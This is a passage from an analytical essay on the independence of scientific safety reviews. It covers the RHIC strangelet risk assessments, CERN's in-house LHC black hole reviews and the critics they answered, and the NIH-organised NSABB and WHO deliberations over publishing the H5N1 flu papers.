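In 2015 he suggested how. The panel had calculated that if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of escaping them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC, but not a much less likely one. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's history, and the Moon's chance of escaping would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so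 its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

The panel and the CERN theorists made other mistakes with the same numbers. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz announced that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound was one chance in 500 million for each year, so over 500 million years it allows for one expected catastrophe, or a 63% chance of at least one. The panel described the same bound as 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a risk 10⁸ times higher would mean one expected catastrophe every five years.

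Each of these slips made the collider look safer than the calculations indicated. One would expect this pattern if the authors' interests had influenced them, but also if they were already sure of the answer and took little care over a point they thought academic. The texts don't contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

After Kent wrote to them, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, recalculated the lunar bounds to make them ten times tighter, and declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They thanked him for his correspondence on risk analysis. Kent considered the revision adequate as science but not as public policy. He understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. Brookhaven, which had appointed the reviewers, was under no obligation to tell anyone about their corrections. As far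 as Kent knew, it never sought approval again on the basis of the new version, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old one.

Kent made a mistake too. His paper originally gave the panel's weakest bound as one in 5,000, twice the correct figure of one in 10,000, and *The Black Hole Case* based its claim about physicists' tolerance for risk on that number. Johnson later tried to derive it from the panel's report, could not, and asked Kent, who corrected it in 2015. Johnson now uses the correct figure. The error had exaggerated the risk and so helped the critics' case, just as the panel's errors had helped its own. Even the corrected bound is too high to be called "comfortable".

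### The defence from theory

Jaffe and colleagues replied that their case did not depend on the Moon, because basic physics ruled out a dangerous strangelet by itself.

In one calculation, the panel supposed that a strangelet assembles from the debris of a collision, one piece at a time. Data from the older Brookhaven accelerator suggest that each additional proton or neutron makes the product about 50 times rarer, and the panel assumed that each added unit of strangeness makes it another five times rarer. A typical dangerous strangelet would weigh as much as 20 protons and neutrons and contain 22 strange quarks. It would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned lifetime. The panel considered even this an overestimate, because they had assumed that the clump would always turn into strange matter once formed.

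Unlike the lunar figures, this is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the model behind it. The panel knew of another proposed mechanism that might favour higher energies, but dismissed it because it did not fit the available data. A tiny probability calculated from the theory does little to reassure people who worry that the theory might be wrong. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, two Harvard physicists, accepted that RHIC was safe but wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough when the Earth was at stake.

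Kent allowed that the theoretical defence might be sound, but objected that it was "not the case that was originally made and publicised". He was only partly right. In the first version, Jaffe and colleagues had already written that theory alone was enough to exclude the danger. But they had added that they tried not to rely on theory alone where possible, and had presented the cosmic rays as "ample reassurance". Theory became their main defence once the cosmic-ray argument had weakened.

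Kent did not dispute the theory, and he said the arguments against dangerous strangelets were generally regarded as convincing. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, thought the risk was tiny. *The Black Hole Case* reports his complaint that most of the colleagues he had consulted cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. He proposed that future reviews include a team assigned to argue that the experiment is dangerous. He also thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid linking them to his doubts.

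The panel's physics therefore stood up much better than its treatment of risk, and the appointments help to explain why. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) called the group "a panel of particle physicists", and it had no other members. A single risk analyst would probably have questioned the "comfortable margin" before the public saw it. An outside body might also have forgotten to appoint one, but Marburger had little reason to look for someone who would ask awkward questions, because he had a finished collider waiting and a panel whose members agreed with one another.

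### A critic with CERN's support

Kent himself had ties to CERN, which was planning ALICE. The theorists whose arithmetic he criticised worked there. In his acknowledgments, he thanks CERN for "financial and other support" during the work, along with the Royal Society and a British research council. He also thanks several physicists for suggesting relevant questions, including John Ellis, who later co-wrote the LHC safety review.

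CERN's support evidently did not lead him to a favourable verdict. If anything, it makes his criticism more credible, since he had more to lose than to gain by embarrassing a laboratory that was helping him. But one outspoken critic cannot show that such money is usually harmless, because researchers who softened their criticism or dropped the subject would leave no record of having done so. Unlike the panel, he did not report to a director who had set his question, and no experiment was waiting for his answer. CERN helped to pay for his work but did not appoint him to judge the laboratory's safety, and that separation may have protected his independence more than a complete absence of CERN money would have.

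### The call for a new review in 2014

RHIC's operation went beyond what the panel had assumed in its original report, which was ten years of collisions between gold nuclei. By 2014 the collider was preparing for its fourteenth run, at 18 times the collision rate of its original design, according to *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* (2014). It had also collided copper and uranium.

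That February, Johnson and Michael Baram, an emeritus law professor at Boston University, called for a new assessment in the International Business Times. Congress had just created a commission to examine whether the Department of Energy's laboratories were worth their cost, and they wanted it to consider the risk from RHIC too. Plans to run the machine at low energy particularly concerned them. The 1999 panel had cited RHIC's high energy as reassuring because it thought strangelets were more likely to form in lower-energy collisions, and the new run would include three weeks at 7.3 GeV per particle instead of the original 100. This is a fair reason to redo the calculation, though not in itself a sign of danger. Slower cosmic rays are much more common, so the evidence from the Moon is also stronger at lower energies.

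Johnson and Baram's proposal would have made the review only partly independent. The law barred employees of the department and its contractors from the commission, but did not clearly exclude scientists who hoped to use the laboratories' machines. The Secretary of Energy would also appoint the members, so the department that owned the collider would again choose its own reviewers. Johnson and Baram recognized this, but could only urge the secretary to appoint people with no personal interest in the laboratories' work.

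When asked about the upgrades, Brookhaven answered that years of collisions had caused "no issue". Johnson replied that this proves less than it seems to, since even the collider's defenders accept that a strangelet might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for many years. When he returned to the subject in 2016, the laboratory had extended the programme again, but nobody had carried out a new safety assessment and the laboratory still referred the public to the 1999 report.

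## Independence of employment: the LHC reviews

None of the physicists who reviewed RHIC were on the staff of the laboratory that ran it. In 2008 CERN gave the main safety review of the LHC to members of its own Theory Division, then asked scientists who were not on its staff to check the result. Both groups relied on one long paper, which a CERN employee had co-written.

### Three layers of review

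Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, reports that CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up the first panel, the LHC Safety Study Group. In 2007, with the collider nearly complete and the public asking questions, CERN's management formed a second, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. The president of the CERN Council, where each member state has one vote, then asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an "independent opinion" on the second group's work. The committee, which advises the Council on the scientific merit of CERN's programme, gave the task to five scientists.

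| Review | Who asked for it | Members | Ties to CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's director-general | Six | One worked at CERN |
| Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | CERN's management | Five | Four worked at CERN; the fifth had ties to CERN and to a Moscow institute |
| Panel of the Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | President of the CERN Council | Five | None on CERN's staff, according to its spokesman |

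CERN called the 2003 panel a "group of independent scientists", although one of the six members was a CERN employee. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent, and all five members came from its Theory Division.

Igor Tkachev is the one member whose affiliation is unclear. In the first version of their report, Ellis and colleagues placed all five members in CERN's Theory Division and gave Tkachev a permanent address at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. A later version listed him only at the Moscow institute. Johnson, who noticed the change, found another paper from 2008 that put him at CERN. Cartlidge counts him as the group's one outsider. He was most likely spending time at CERN while keeping his job in Moscow. If so, CERN was hosting him during the review, and he lacked independence of employment even though his career depended less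 on CERN than his colleagues' did.

CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008) described the group as scientists from CERN, the Moscow institute and the University of California, Santa Barbara, which made it sound more varied than it was. The Santa Barbara scientist was presumably Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the paper behind the group's report but was not one of the group's five members.

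The Scientific Policy Committee's panel had five members: Gerard 't Hooft, Fabio Zwirner, Bryan Webber, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza and Peter Braun-Munzinger. James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, told Cartlidge that the committee's members came from outside CERN. That would make the panel members independent of CERN as an employer, but they could still have had a stake in the LHC, as Busza had in RHIC. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research. The committee named the five in its report but did not give their employers, any payment for the review or any part they had in LHC experiments, so readers could not tell from the report whether they were waiting for the collider's data.

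The panel also had little time. It received the documents, including a paper of about ninety pages, in May 2008, and the full committee of 20 unanimously approved the panel's conclusions before the Council met on 20 June. By then, five of the collider's eight sectors were at or near their operating temperature.

### From evaporation to white dwarfs

In 1999 the RHIC panel called a collider powerful enough to make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream". Two years later Giddings and another theorist calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. The 2003 group accepted that this could happen but concluded that the black holes would pose no conceivable risk, because they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation.

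Some theorists then questioned whether black holes would evaporate. Adam Helfer, a mathematician at the University of Missouri, argued in 2003 that the prediction rested on "dubious assumptions". A year later William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation was still an open question. Unruh did not think the LHC was dangerous, and told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. But the paper made it harder for CERN to base its whole case on a process that nobody had observed.

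In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would not evaporate. They thought this very improbable, since a black hole made from ordinary particles has no property that would prevent it from decaying back into ordinary particles, and so should be able to do so. Michelangelo Mangano was a CERN theorist and a member of the 2008 safety group.

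They then asked how fast such a black hole would grow. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is much stronger than usual at very short range, but beyond a certain "crossover" distance it fades to its ordinary weakness. A microscopic black hole can grow quickly only while it feeds within the range of the stronger force. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a dense star, and reached two results:

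- If the crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would need longer to become dangerous than the Sun has left to live.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so every possible crossover distance falls into at least one of them. The second result matters most when there are only one or two extra dimensions. With two, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years in the worst case. But white dwarfs would not last long either, and some are more than a billion years old.

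The stars had to be dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole, and their magnetic fields had to be weak enough to let cosmic rays arrive at full energy. Johnson counts eight white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano found suitable. Neutron stars are denser, but their stronger magnetic fields made them less conclusive evidence.

Johnson describes the history as a series of confident arguments that physicists quietly dropped once someone found a flaw. He exaggerates when he writes, in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate before they reached the walls of the detector, and used the white dwarfs to cover the case in which they did not. Johnson is right that the 1999 assurance failed, but the 2008 group added to the 2003 argument rather than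 abandoning it.

### What the insiders got right

The 2003 panel, with five outsiders among its six members, relied on black holes evaporating. CERN's own physicists then examined what would happen if they did not evaporate, and published the weak points they found. They conceded that the Earth's survival alone could not rule out danger from neutral black holes, and that in some scenarios the Earth would not last long enough to "provide comfortable constraints".

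This counts in favour of in-house review. The comparison with the 2003 panel is not quite fair, because that panel reported before Unruh published his doubts. But Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on the problem and could consult specialists in black holes, cosmic rays and white dwarfs. CERN's interest in starting the collider may even have made the work more thorough, since an obvious flaw would have invited further protests. The same interest gave CERN much less reason to look for flaws that no critic was likely to notice.

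*Probing the Improbable* (2008) cites the paper as a good example of limiting a risk with several separate arguments. The Scientific Policy Committee's panel warned that the evidence from white dwarfs would need further work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later addressed that problem for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

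Giddings had closer ties to CERN than his job in California suggests. According to Johnson, CERN had approved him for a visiting post in 2006, and he held it in 2009 but had no official affiliation while he worked on the main paper. As Johnson says, that paper did not report the tie, but *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (Giddings and Mangano 2008), a short reply to a critic from August 2008, listed Giddings at both Santa Barbara and CERN. Either the affiliation began earlier than Johnson thought or Giddings listed it in advance.

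Giddings had other interests too. The US Department of Energy, which helped fund the LHC, also supported his work on the paper. He had predicted that the LHC might produce black holes, and only a working collider could test the prediction. But according to Johnson, Giddings himself said he took on the safety study because his earlier paper had raised so many questions.

The weakness of the arrangement was that the later reviews depended heavily on this one paper. Mangano co-wrote it and then sat on the group that relied on it. He and Giddings thanked the group's other four members for their advice, so those four were assessing work they had helped to shape. The Scientific Policy Committee's panel had weaker ties to the paper, but its report contains no new calculation. The later endorsements therefore gave only limited protection against any subtle error in the paper.

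The verdict also became stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the committee's panel wrote that "irrefutable observational data" excluded any possibility of danger. Nothing in the committee's report justifies the stronger wording. Johnson goes too far, though, when he accuses the panel of inventing an argument from the survival of the Sun, because Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun as evidence that electrically charged black holes are harmless.

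### The comparison with a drug company

Johnson asks readers to imagine a drug company that declares a new drug safe on the word of five employees, who rely on research by one company scientist and one outside scientist who is about to take up a visiting post there. He says this would be "a scandal of epic proportions" and that particle physicists have never explained why different standards should apply to them.

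The comparison with drug companies holds for the reviewers' incentives. CERN had committed itself to the LHC so heavily that it had little other research left. Finding the LHC dangerous would have threatened CERN employees' main project and perhaps their jobs, much as a failed drug can threaten jobs at the company that developed it. CERN has no shareholders, but its scientists still had reason to want the laboratory to survive.

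The comparison with drug trials fails because outsiders had access to CERN's evidence. A drug company runs its own trials and holds the results, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has left out a patient with unfavourable results or an entire study. CERN's safety case used published equations and astronomers' observations of cosmic rays and stars. Anyone with the right training could check it, and within seven weeks one critic had used the paper's own formulas to argue against its conclusion. A reviewer's employer matters less when outsiders have the same evidence, although it still affects which possibilities the reviewer thinks worth investigating.

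Johnson's example also leaves out the regulator. Drug companies routinely test their own products, and the public relies on an outside agency to examine the results and decide whether to allow the sale. Particle colliders had no such agency. The closest equivalent was the CERN Council, whose member states owned the project. The main scandal in Johnson's example would be that the company could approve its own drug, and in that respect the comparison fits CERN well.

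An agency would have struggled to find particle physicists with no connection to the LHC. Johnson acknowledges in his later article that half the field came to CERN for research and that the other half were largely friends and acquaintances of those who did. But the 2008 argument depended heavily on how matter falls into black holes and how white dwarfs age. Many astrophysicists understood these subjects and did not need a collider. CERN could have asked a group of them to check the paper before it went to the Council.

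The comparison understates the need for outside review in one respect. A company tests a drug on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, and can withdraw it if patients fall ill. If a stable black hole had settled inside the Earth, nobody could have removed it.

### John Ellis's "foregone conclusion"

John Ellis, one of the five members of the 2008 group, discussed the reviews with Cartlidge in 2010. Johnson later quoted Ellis as calling them a "foregone conclusion", and wrote that the remark seemed to confirm a suspicion that the researchers had started from the answer they wanted.

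The interview supports a milder reading. Ellis had just said that he found it interesting to see why each new speculation about collider safety posed no risk, but that the explanation always relied on cosmic rays. Cartlidge asked whether the reviews were therefore no more than a curiosity. Ellis agreed, said they had no scientific motivation and used the phrase that Johnson quotes. He then added that the community had "the right to expect CERN to demonstrate the validity of the safety arguments". Johnson prints the full answer in a footnote.

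Ellis was saying that the physics left no doubt about the answer, not that anyone had fixed the result. He was also speaking after the reviews had ended and the collider had started. His confidence is still a concern, because a reviewer who is sure that the cosmic-ray argument will always work in the end has little reason to look for a case where it fails. The simple version had failed for neutral black holes, and Giddings and Mangano needed nine months to repair it.

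A talk that Ellis gave to CERN staff in August 2008 is stronger evidence that he saw himself as an advocate. *The Black Hole Case* reports that he wanted "to provide the ammunition" for persuading other people that the LHC was safe. He called some critics "nuts" and said the best answer to them was to get the machine running, because within weeks everyone would know that his group had been right. But a few weeks without incident would have proved little, since in the scenarios his group had studied, a black hole could grow unnoticed for thousands of years. He may have meant the remark as a joke for a friendly audience. Still, Ellis had helped to write the safety report and was now rallying staff to defend the LHC, and a reviewer from outside CERN would have had less reason to do both.

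### Rainer Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, published a reply as a private individual seven weeks after the Giddings and Mangano paper appeared. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) called their work excellent and did not predict a disaster, but argued that they had left some risk unexamined.

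His main argument used a model that two other physicists, Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, had published in 2002. In this model a very small black hole radiates only weakly, but its radiation increases as it gains mass. Plaga worked through an example:

1. The LHC makes a black hole that would take about two seconds to evaporate, and the Earth captures it.
2. It swallows matter so quickly that it weighs about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second.
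3. Its radiation is now strong enough to hold back the surrounding matter. It stops growing, because it radiates energy as fast as it takes in mass.
4. It stays at that size and releases as much energy every second as 12 megatons of TNT.

Near the surface, the black hole would look like a major nuclear explosion at CERN every second. Deep in the Earth, it would eventually cause catastrophic heating and earthquakes. A white dwarf containing the same black hole would look almost the same as before, because the extra heat would be too faint for astronomers to notice. In that case, the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the Earth was safe.

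Plaga's second argument concerned the lightest black holes. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain mass, because existing theory cannot reliably describe lighter ones. Plaga replied that this limit was sensible in ordinary research but not in a safety study, because the lighter ones might interact less with matter and pass straight through a white dwarf.

He suggested that CERN raise the collision energy in small steps, avoid runs in which it analysed almost none of the collisions, and set its detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole so that operators could stop the machine. He compared these precautions to the safeguards biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA.

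Giddings and Mangano responded to Plaga's paper 19 days after it appeared. They wrote that, by the standard formula, a black hole of the size in his example would emit about a ten-millionth of a watt, roughly 10²³ times less than he claimed. Yet his black hole was supposed to radiate less than the standard theory predicts. They thought he had combined a mass and a radius that do not belong together. They also called his underlying model implausible for black holes that large, and promised to explain why later.

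Plaga responded that he had not misapplied the standard formula but had deliberately used a different one, taken from the Casadio and Harms model. Giddings and Mangano's reply only partly addressed his point, because they had shown that his result conflicted with standard theory, whereas he was asking what would happen if standard theory was wrong. They did not address his second argument. Johnson, writing in 2009, found no further answer from them.

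The best evidence against Plaga came from the physicists whose model he had borrowed. In 2009 Casadio, Harms and Sergio Fabi, who worked at universities in Italy and Alabama, argued that their model did not allow catastrophic growth at the LHC. Plaga replied that they had assumed a convenient value, about one micrometre, for an unknown length that describes how sharply the extra dimension curves. He calculated that the danger began at about 15 micrometres, and experiments had ruled out only values above 44. His argument was a weak basis for alarm but not an obvious mistake, since the remaining disagreement was about a narrow range of values within a speculative model.

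The way CERN handled the dispute is harder to defend. Giddings and Mangano, whose paper Plaga had criticised, decided which of his points to answer and when to stop. Nobody asked the Scientific Policy Committee's panel to judge the exchange, though one of its members, 't Hooft, sent Plaga critical comments on a draft. CERN had taken more care with another critic, the German chaos theorist Otto Rössler, who thought the Earth might last only a little over five years. It arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to assess Rössler's argument, and Nicolai found it invalid. Although CERN chose Nicolai, he did not work there and had no paper of his own to defend.

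CERN did begin at lower energy, though for a different reason. In September 2008 an electrical fault damaged 53 of the collider's magnet units, and engineers decided to restart it at half its design energy.

### The courts

Opponents of the LHC also tried to get a court to examine the safety case. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had raised the alarm about RHIC, sued in Hawaii in 2008. They relied on a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and argued that it applied because the US government had helped pay for the LHC. Even if they had won, they would have gained only a delay while officials prepared the study.

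Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the American contribution was too small a part of the project for the law to apply. She did not rule on whether the collider was safe, so supporters of the LHC cannot fairly cite the dismissal as a finding in their favour. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request without giving reasons. Cartlidge reports that no court had ruled on the merits by early 2010.

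Don Lincoln, an American physicist who worked on one of the LHC's experiments, thought this was a good thing. He told Cartlidge that a trial can give undue weight to a scientifically weak argument if a lawyer presents it skilfully. Johnson accepts that judges cannot redo the physics, but thinks they can examine how the reviewers reached their verdict, including who employed them and how they treated dissent. His proposal would at least have put those questions to someone outside particle physics.

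Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take their objections to the political process. But the United States was only an observer at CERN, so even a sympathetic American government would have had no vote in the Council.

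## Independence from the funder and its agenda: the H5N1 reviews

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the two bird flu papers. Unlike the CERN employees who reviewed the LHC, its members did not work for the agency that had funded the research, in this case the National Institutes of Health (NIH). But NIH staff planned the board's meetings and prepared its background papers. After the board reversed its advice in March 2012, one of its members accused officials of arranging the meeting to produce that result.

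### What NIH controlled

NIH belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012) authorized the HHS secretary to appoint up to 25 voting members after consulting the agencies that carry out or fund life sciences research. The power to choose reviewers therefore lay with NIH's parent department rather than with NIH itself.

Twenty-two members signed a public explanation of their first verdict, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Sixteen gave a university or medical school as their address, and the rest worked for companies, foundations or research contractors. One of the 22, Susan Ehrlich, was a retired judge.

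The board's members were closer to flu research and its funders than their chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, suggested. At a Senate hearing in April 2012, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), he described them as outside "the small influenza research community" and independent of the funding agencies. But Michael Osterholm, who became the board's sharpest internal critic, directed one of five flu research centres that NIH supported. NIH is also the main public funder of American medical research, so other academic biologists on the board had reason to stay on good terms with it.

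Members served as "special government employees", outside advisers who must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. An NIH official reminded members of those rules at a later meeting, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2022). Under the charter described on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, members who recuse themselves do not count towards the quorum, so the others can still vote. These rules cover what individual members might gain or lose, but not the interests of the agency that organises the meeting.

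NIH was responsible for planning and running the board's meetings, developing background materials, and supporting or overseeing its reports, according to Holohan's *NSABB Structure and Operations*. The board reported to the government through Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). The board also did not choose its own questions. When a senator asked Keim at the Senate committee's hearing whether the board would help with a new policy, he answered, to laughter, that it took on whatever the administration gave it and nothing else.

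NIH's director, Francis Collins, later announced that the government accepted the board's final advice. NIH had thus funded the experiments, run the review and helped decide how to respond. It had held a similar double role over recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

### The first verdict

In December 2011 the board nevertheless advised the government, unanimously, to keep the details of both NIH-funded studies out of print. Its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences, and HHS agreed with the recommendation. The caution came partly from within the field, since Robert Webster, a leading flu virologist, contributed substantially to the members' published explanation.

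NIH's press statement described the NSABB as "an independent expert committee" but added, unprompted, that the board "supports the overall goals" of NIH, which made the claim of independence harder to believe.

The board's plan also relied on officials to carry it out. Members wanted the public to see the main findings while researchers and health officials with a legitimate need received the full papers. Only the government could set up such a system, and the two journals had agreed to cut details from the papers only if it did, according to Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. If officials decided that the system was impossible, the board would lose its preferred option.

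### Twenty-two people in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own closed meeting on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited 22 people, whose names and posts appear in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Releases List of Participants* (2012). At least 13 of them worked in laboratories that specialised in flu or had a direct interest in the two papers.

| Participants, by listed post | Number | What they stood to gain from publication |
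|---|---|---|
| The laboratories that did the two studies | 3 | Credit for the work |
| WHO's network of flu laboratories | 7 | Data for surveillance, and freedom to do similar research |
| NIH | 1 | A return on research it had funded |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 2 | Two prominent papers |
| Everyone else | 9 | Varied |

The three people from the study laboratories were Fouchier, Kawaoka and Albert Osterhaus, who headed Fouchier's institute. Anthony Fauci ran the infectious disease institute at NIH. The remaining nine included Keim, health officials from Indonesia and the Netherlands, and a single ethicist. Three others among the nine were virologists or scientists at national health institutes who may well have worked on flu too, so 13 is a conservative count.

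Fouchier would gain or lose a major publication, while the head of a flu laboratory in Melbourne or Hong Kong had a much weaker stake. Such laboratory heads also knew better than almost anyone whether the data would help to track the virus, so the meeting would have been less informed without them. But seven of them, alongside three people from the laboratories under review, left little room for anyone whose main concern was misuse.

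WHO said openly that it had invited people with "direct involvement in, or knowledge of" the work, and that it had asked them for practical solutions rather than a debate about the wider social questions. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Group Keeps Lid On Bird Flu Lab Results* (2012) described the group as "various interested parties". Fouchier told reporters that the group was "a group of experts on influenza research" and that scientists still needed to consult more widely, as AFP reported in *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012).

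The group preferred to publish both papers in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Participants rejected the NSABB's plan for limited access as unworkable. Officials would have had to decide who could see the details, send them securely to laboratories around the world, and keep them secret afterwards. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed.

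Those objections are serious regardless of who made them. But who the participants were does matter for the group's judgment that the benefits outweighed the risk, because they had to weigh the value of their own field against a danger to everyone else. The legal scholar David Fidler and other experts told Butler that the meeting had not addressed the overall risks and benefits at all.

Fauci's presence at the Geneva meeting did not give the funder the result it wanted, at least not openly. The American government's official position was still to withhold the details, and Fidler said that its representatives and Keim still opposed full publication. But the meeting led the government to ask the NSABB to meet again to consider revised papers and the new information from Geneva. By then, officials regarded limited access as impractical.

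### The meeting of 29 and 30 March

The board met in private and questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. It also heard from Kawaoka, from a third scientist who had worked with both teams, and from officials including WHO's assistant director-general for health security. Intelligence officers gave a classified briefing. The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

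Osterholm supported the first decision and opposed the second. On 12 April he sent Patterson a six-page letter, with copies to the rest of the board, and someone leaked it to the press. The fullest account is CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm's centre at the University of Minnesota publishes CIDRAP News, as the article acknowledges.

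He wrote that the agenda and list of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 Flu Continues* quotes a fuller version, in which he blamed both NIH's staff and "other U.S. government officials". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials had cared more about getting out of a difficult situation than about weighing the risks and benefits carefully.

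Osterholm's most specific complaint was about the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's advice would affect them too. Senior flu researchers who did not do such experiments were not among them, though Osterholm said he had personally tried to get them a hearing. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces his quotation from one of these researchers, a virologist who thought some outspoken colleagues were understating the danger of full publication. The virologist was undecided about the best policy but feared "a rush to judgment" within the field.

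Osterholm also objected that nobody had spoken to the board from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Organisation for Animal Health, which help countries find and control bird flu in poultry. Their officials had told him that the new data would change little in most of the affected countries without much more money and government commitment. The board instead heard about the benefits for surveillance from people who did not do that work day to day, including the papers' authors. It heard no detailed evidence that the data would help make vaccines or drugs.

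He called the classified briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had attended. By his account, it did not consider that a rogue scientist or a careless laboratory might try to repeat the experiments. He also warned that Fouchier already had further results that would raise the same problem, so the board had only "kicked the can down the road".

### NIH's answer

Patterson replied on 25 April, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises the letter point by point. NIH at first refused to give the letter to journalists, then released it after sharing it with Congress.

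She wrote that Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting's purpose. HHS had asked the board to judge revised manuscripts and new data, not to reconsider its December verdict on the original manuscripts. NIH had invited additional flu experts to inform the discussion and present information from the Geneva meeting. "There was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee," she wrote.

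Patterson said that her staff had sent the draft agenda to every member on 21 March, and that a search of their email had found no comments from Osterholm and no suggestions of other experts. This contradicts Osterholm's claim that he had tried to get people invited, and it is unclear from the published accounts who was right. Even if Osterholm never replied, members had only a week's notice of the draft agenda, which gave them little say in planning the meeting.

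Patterson also thought the board needed fewer outside experts than Osterholm thought it did. Its members were themselves experts the government had chosen to give impartial advice, and they had discussed at length whether the papers would help someone misuse the research. A US Department of Agriculture official and WHO's assistant director-general had brought knowledge of surveillance and control. Osterholm himself had presented some of the arguments he said were missing, including one about the return of an old flu strain in 1977, which some scientists attribute to a laboratory accident.

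She could not discuss what was in the security briefing, but several agencies had taken part, and many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful". Osterholm had confused the board's narrow task with a much larger debate continuing elsewhere when he complained about postponing the problem. If the details were withheld, the countries most at risk from H5N1 might conclude that the United States was hiding vital health information from them.

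### What the board's chairman conceded

The next day Keim discussed Osterholm's letter with the Senate committee and agreed that the list of witnesses was biased. The main speakers were the investigators, who had an obvious conflict of interest because they wanted prestigious journals to publish their work. The third scientist also had reason to see the benefits more clearly than the risks. Keim did not think this had done any harm, since board members examined other scientists' claims for a living and had plenty of time to ask hard questions.

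That defence covers what the witnesses said, since a good scientist can spot an exaggerated claim in a colleague's presentation. But even a good scientist cannot question someone who is not there. Patterson was right that Osterholm raised several of the missing arguments, and the six dissenters wrote that existing surveillance could make little use of the data. Still, a colleague's report of what animal health officials told him carries less weight than their own testimony, especially when the colleague has already taken a side.

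Keim's comments on the security briefing are more troubling. The officers told the board that publishing would add little risk and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences, but they based this on information too secret for the members to see. Keim said that the board "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith" and was "perhaps a little bit naive". He believed that the briefing greatly affected the members' decisions.

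Fauci disagreed with Osterholm about the briefing and said that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence, and he may have been right to. The briefing came from intelligence agencies, which had not funded the flu studies, and nobody has shown that NIH influenced its contents. But a board that must accept a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it is not judging that point independently.

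### New evidence or a managed vote?

NIH and the board explained the reversal more simply, saying that the evidence had changed. In their January article, the members had written that one team's altered virus spread efficiently between mammals and remained highly dangerous. By March the majority thought that neither paper described a virus with both properties. In its statement after the meeting, NSABB (2012) said the additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation".

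Fouchier's own account had changed. In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012), a risk-communication consultant who has advised government agencies on flu, follows Fouchier's public remarks over several months. In November 2011 Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and journalists reported that it had killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Sandman found no public correction from Fouchier until February 2012, when the argument over publication was at its height. Fauci later told the Senate that the ferrets infected through the air had not died.

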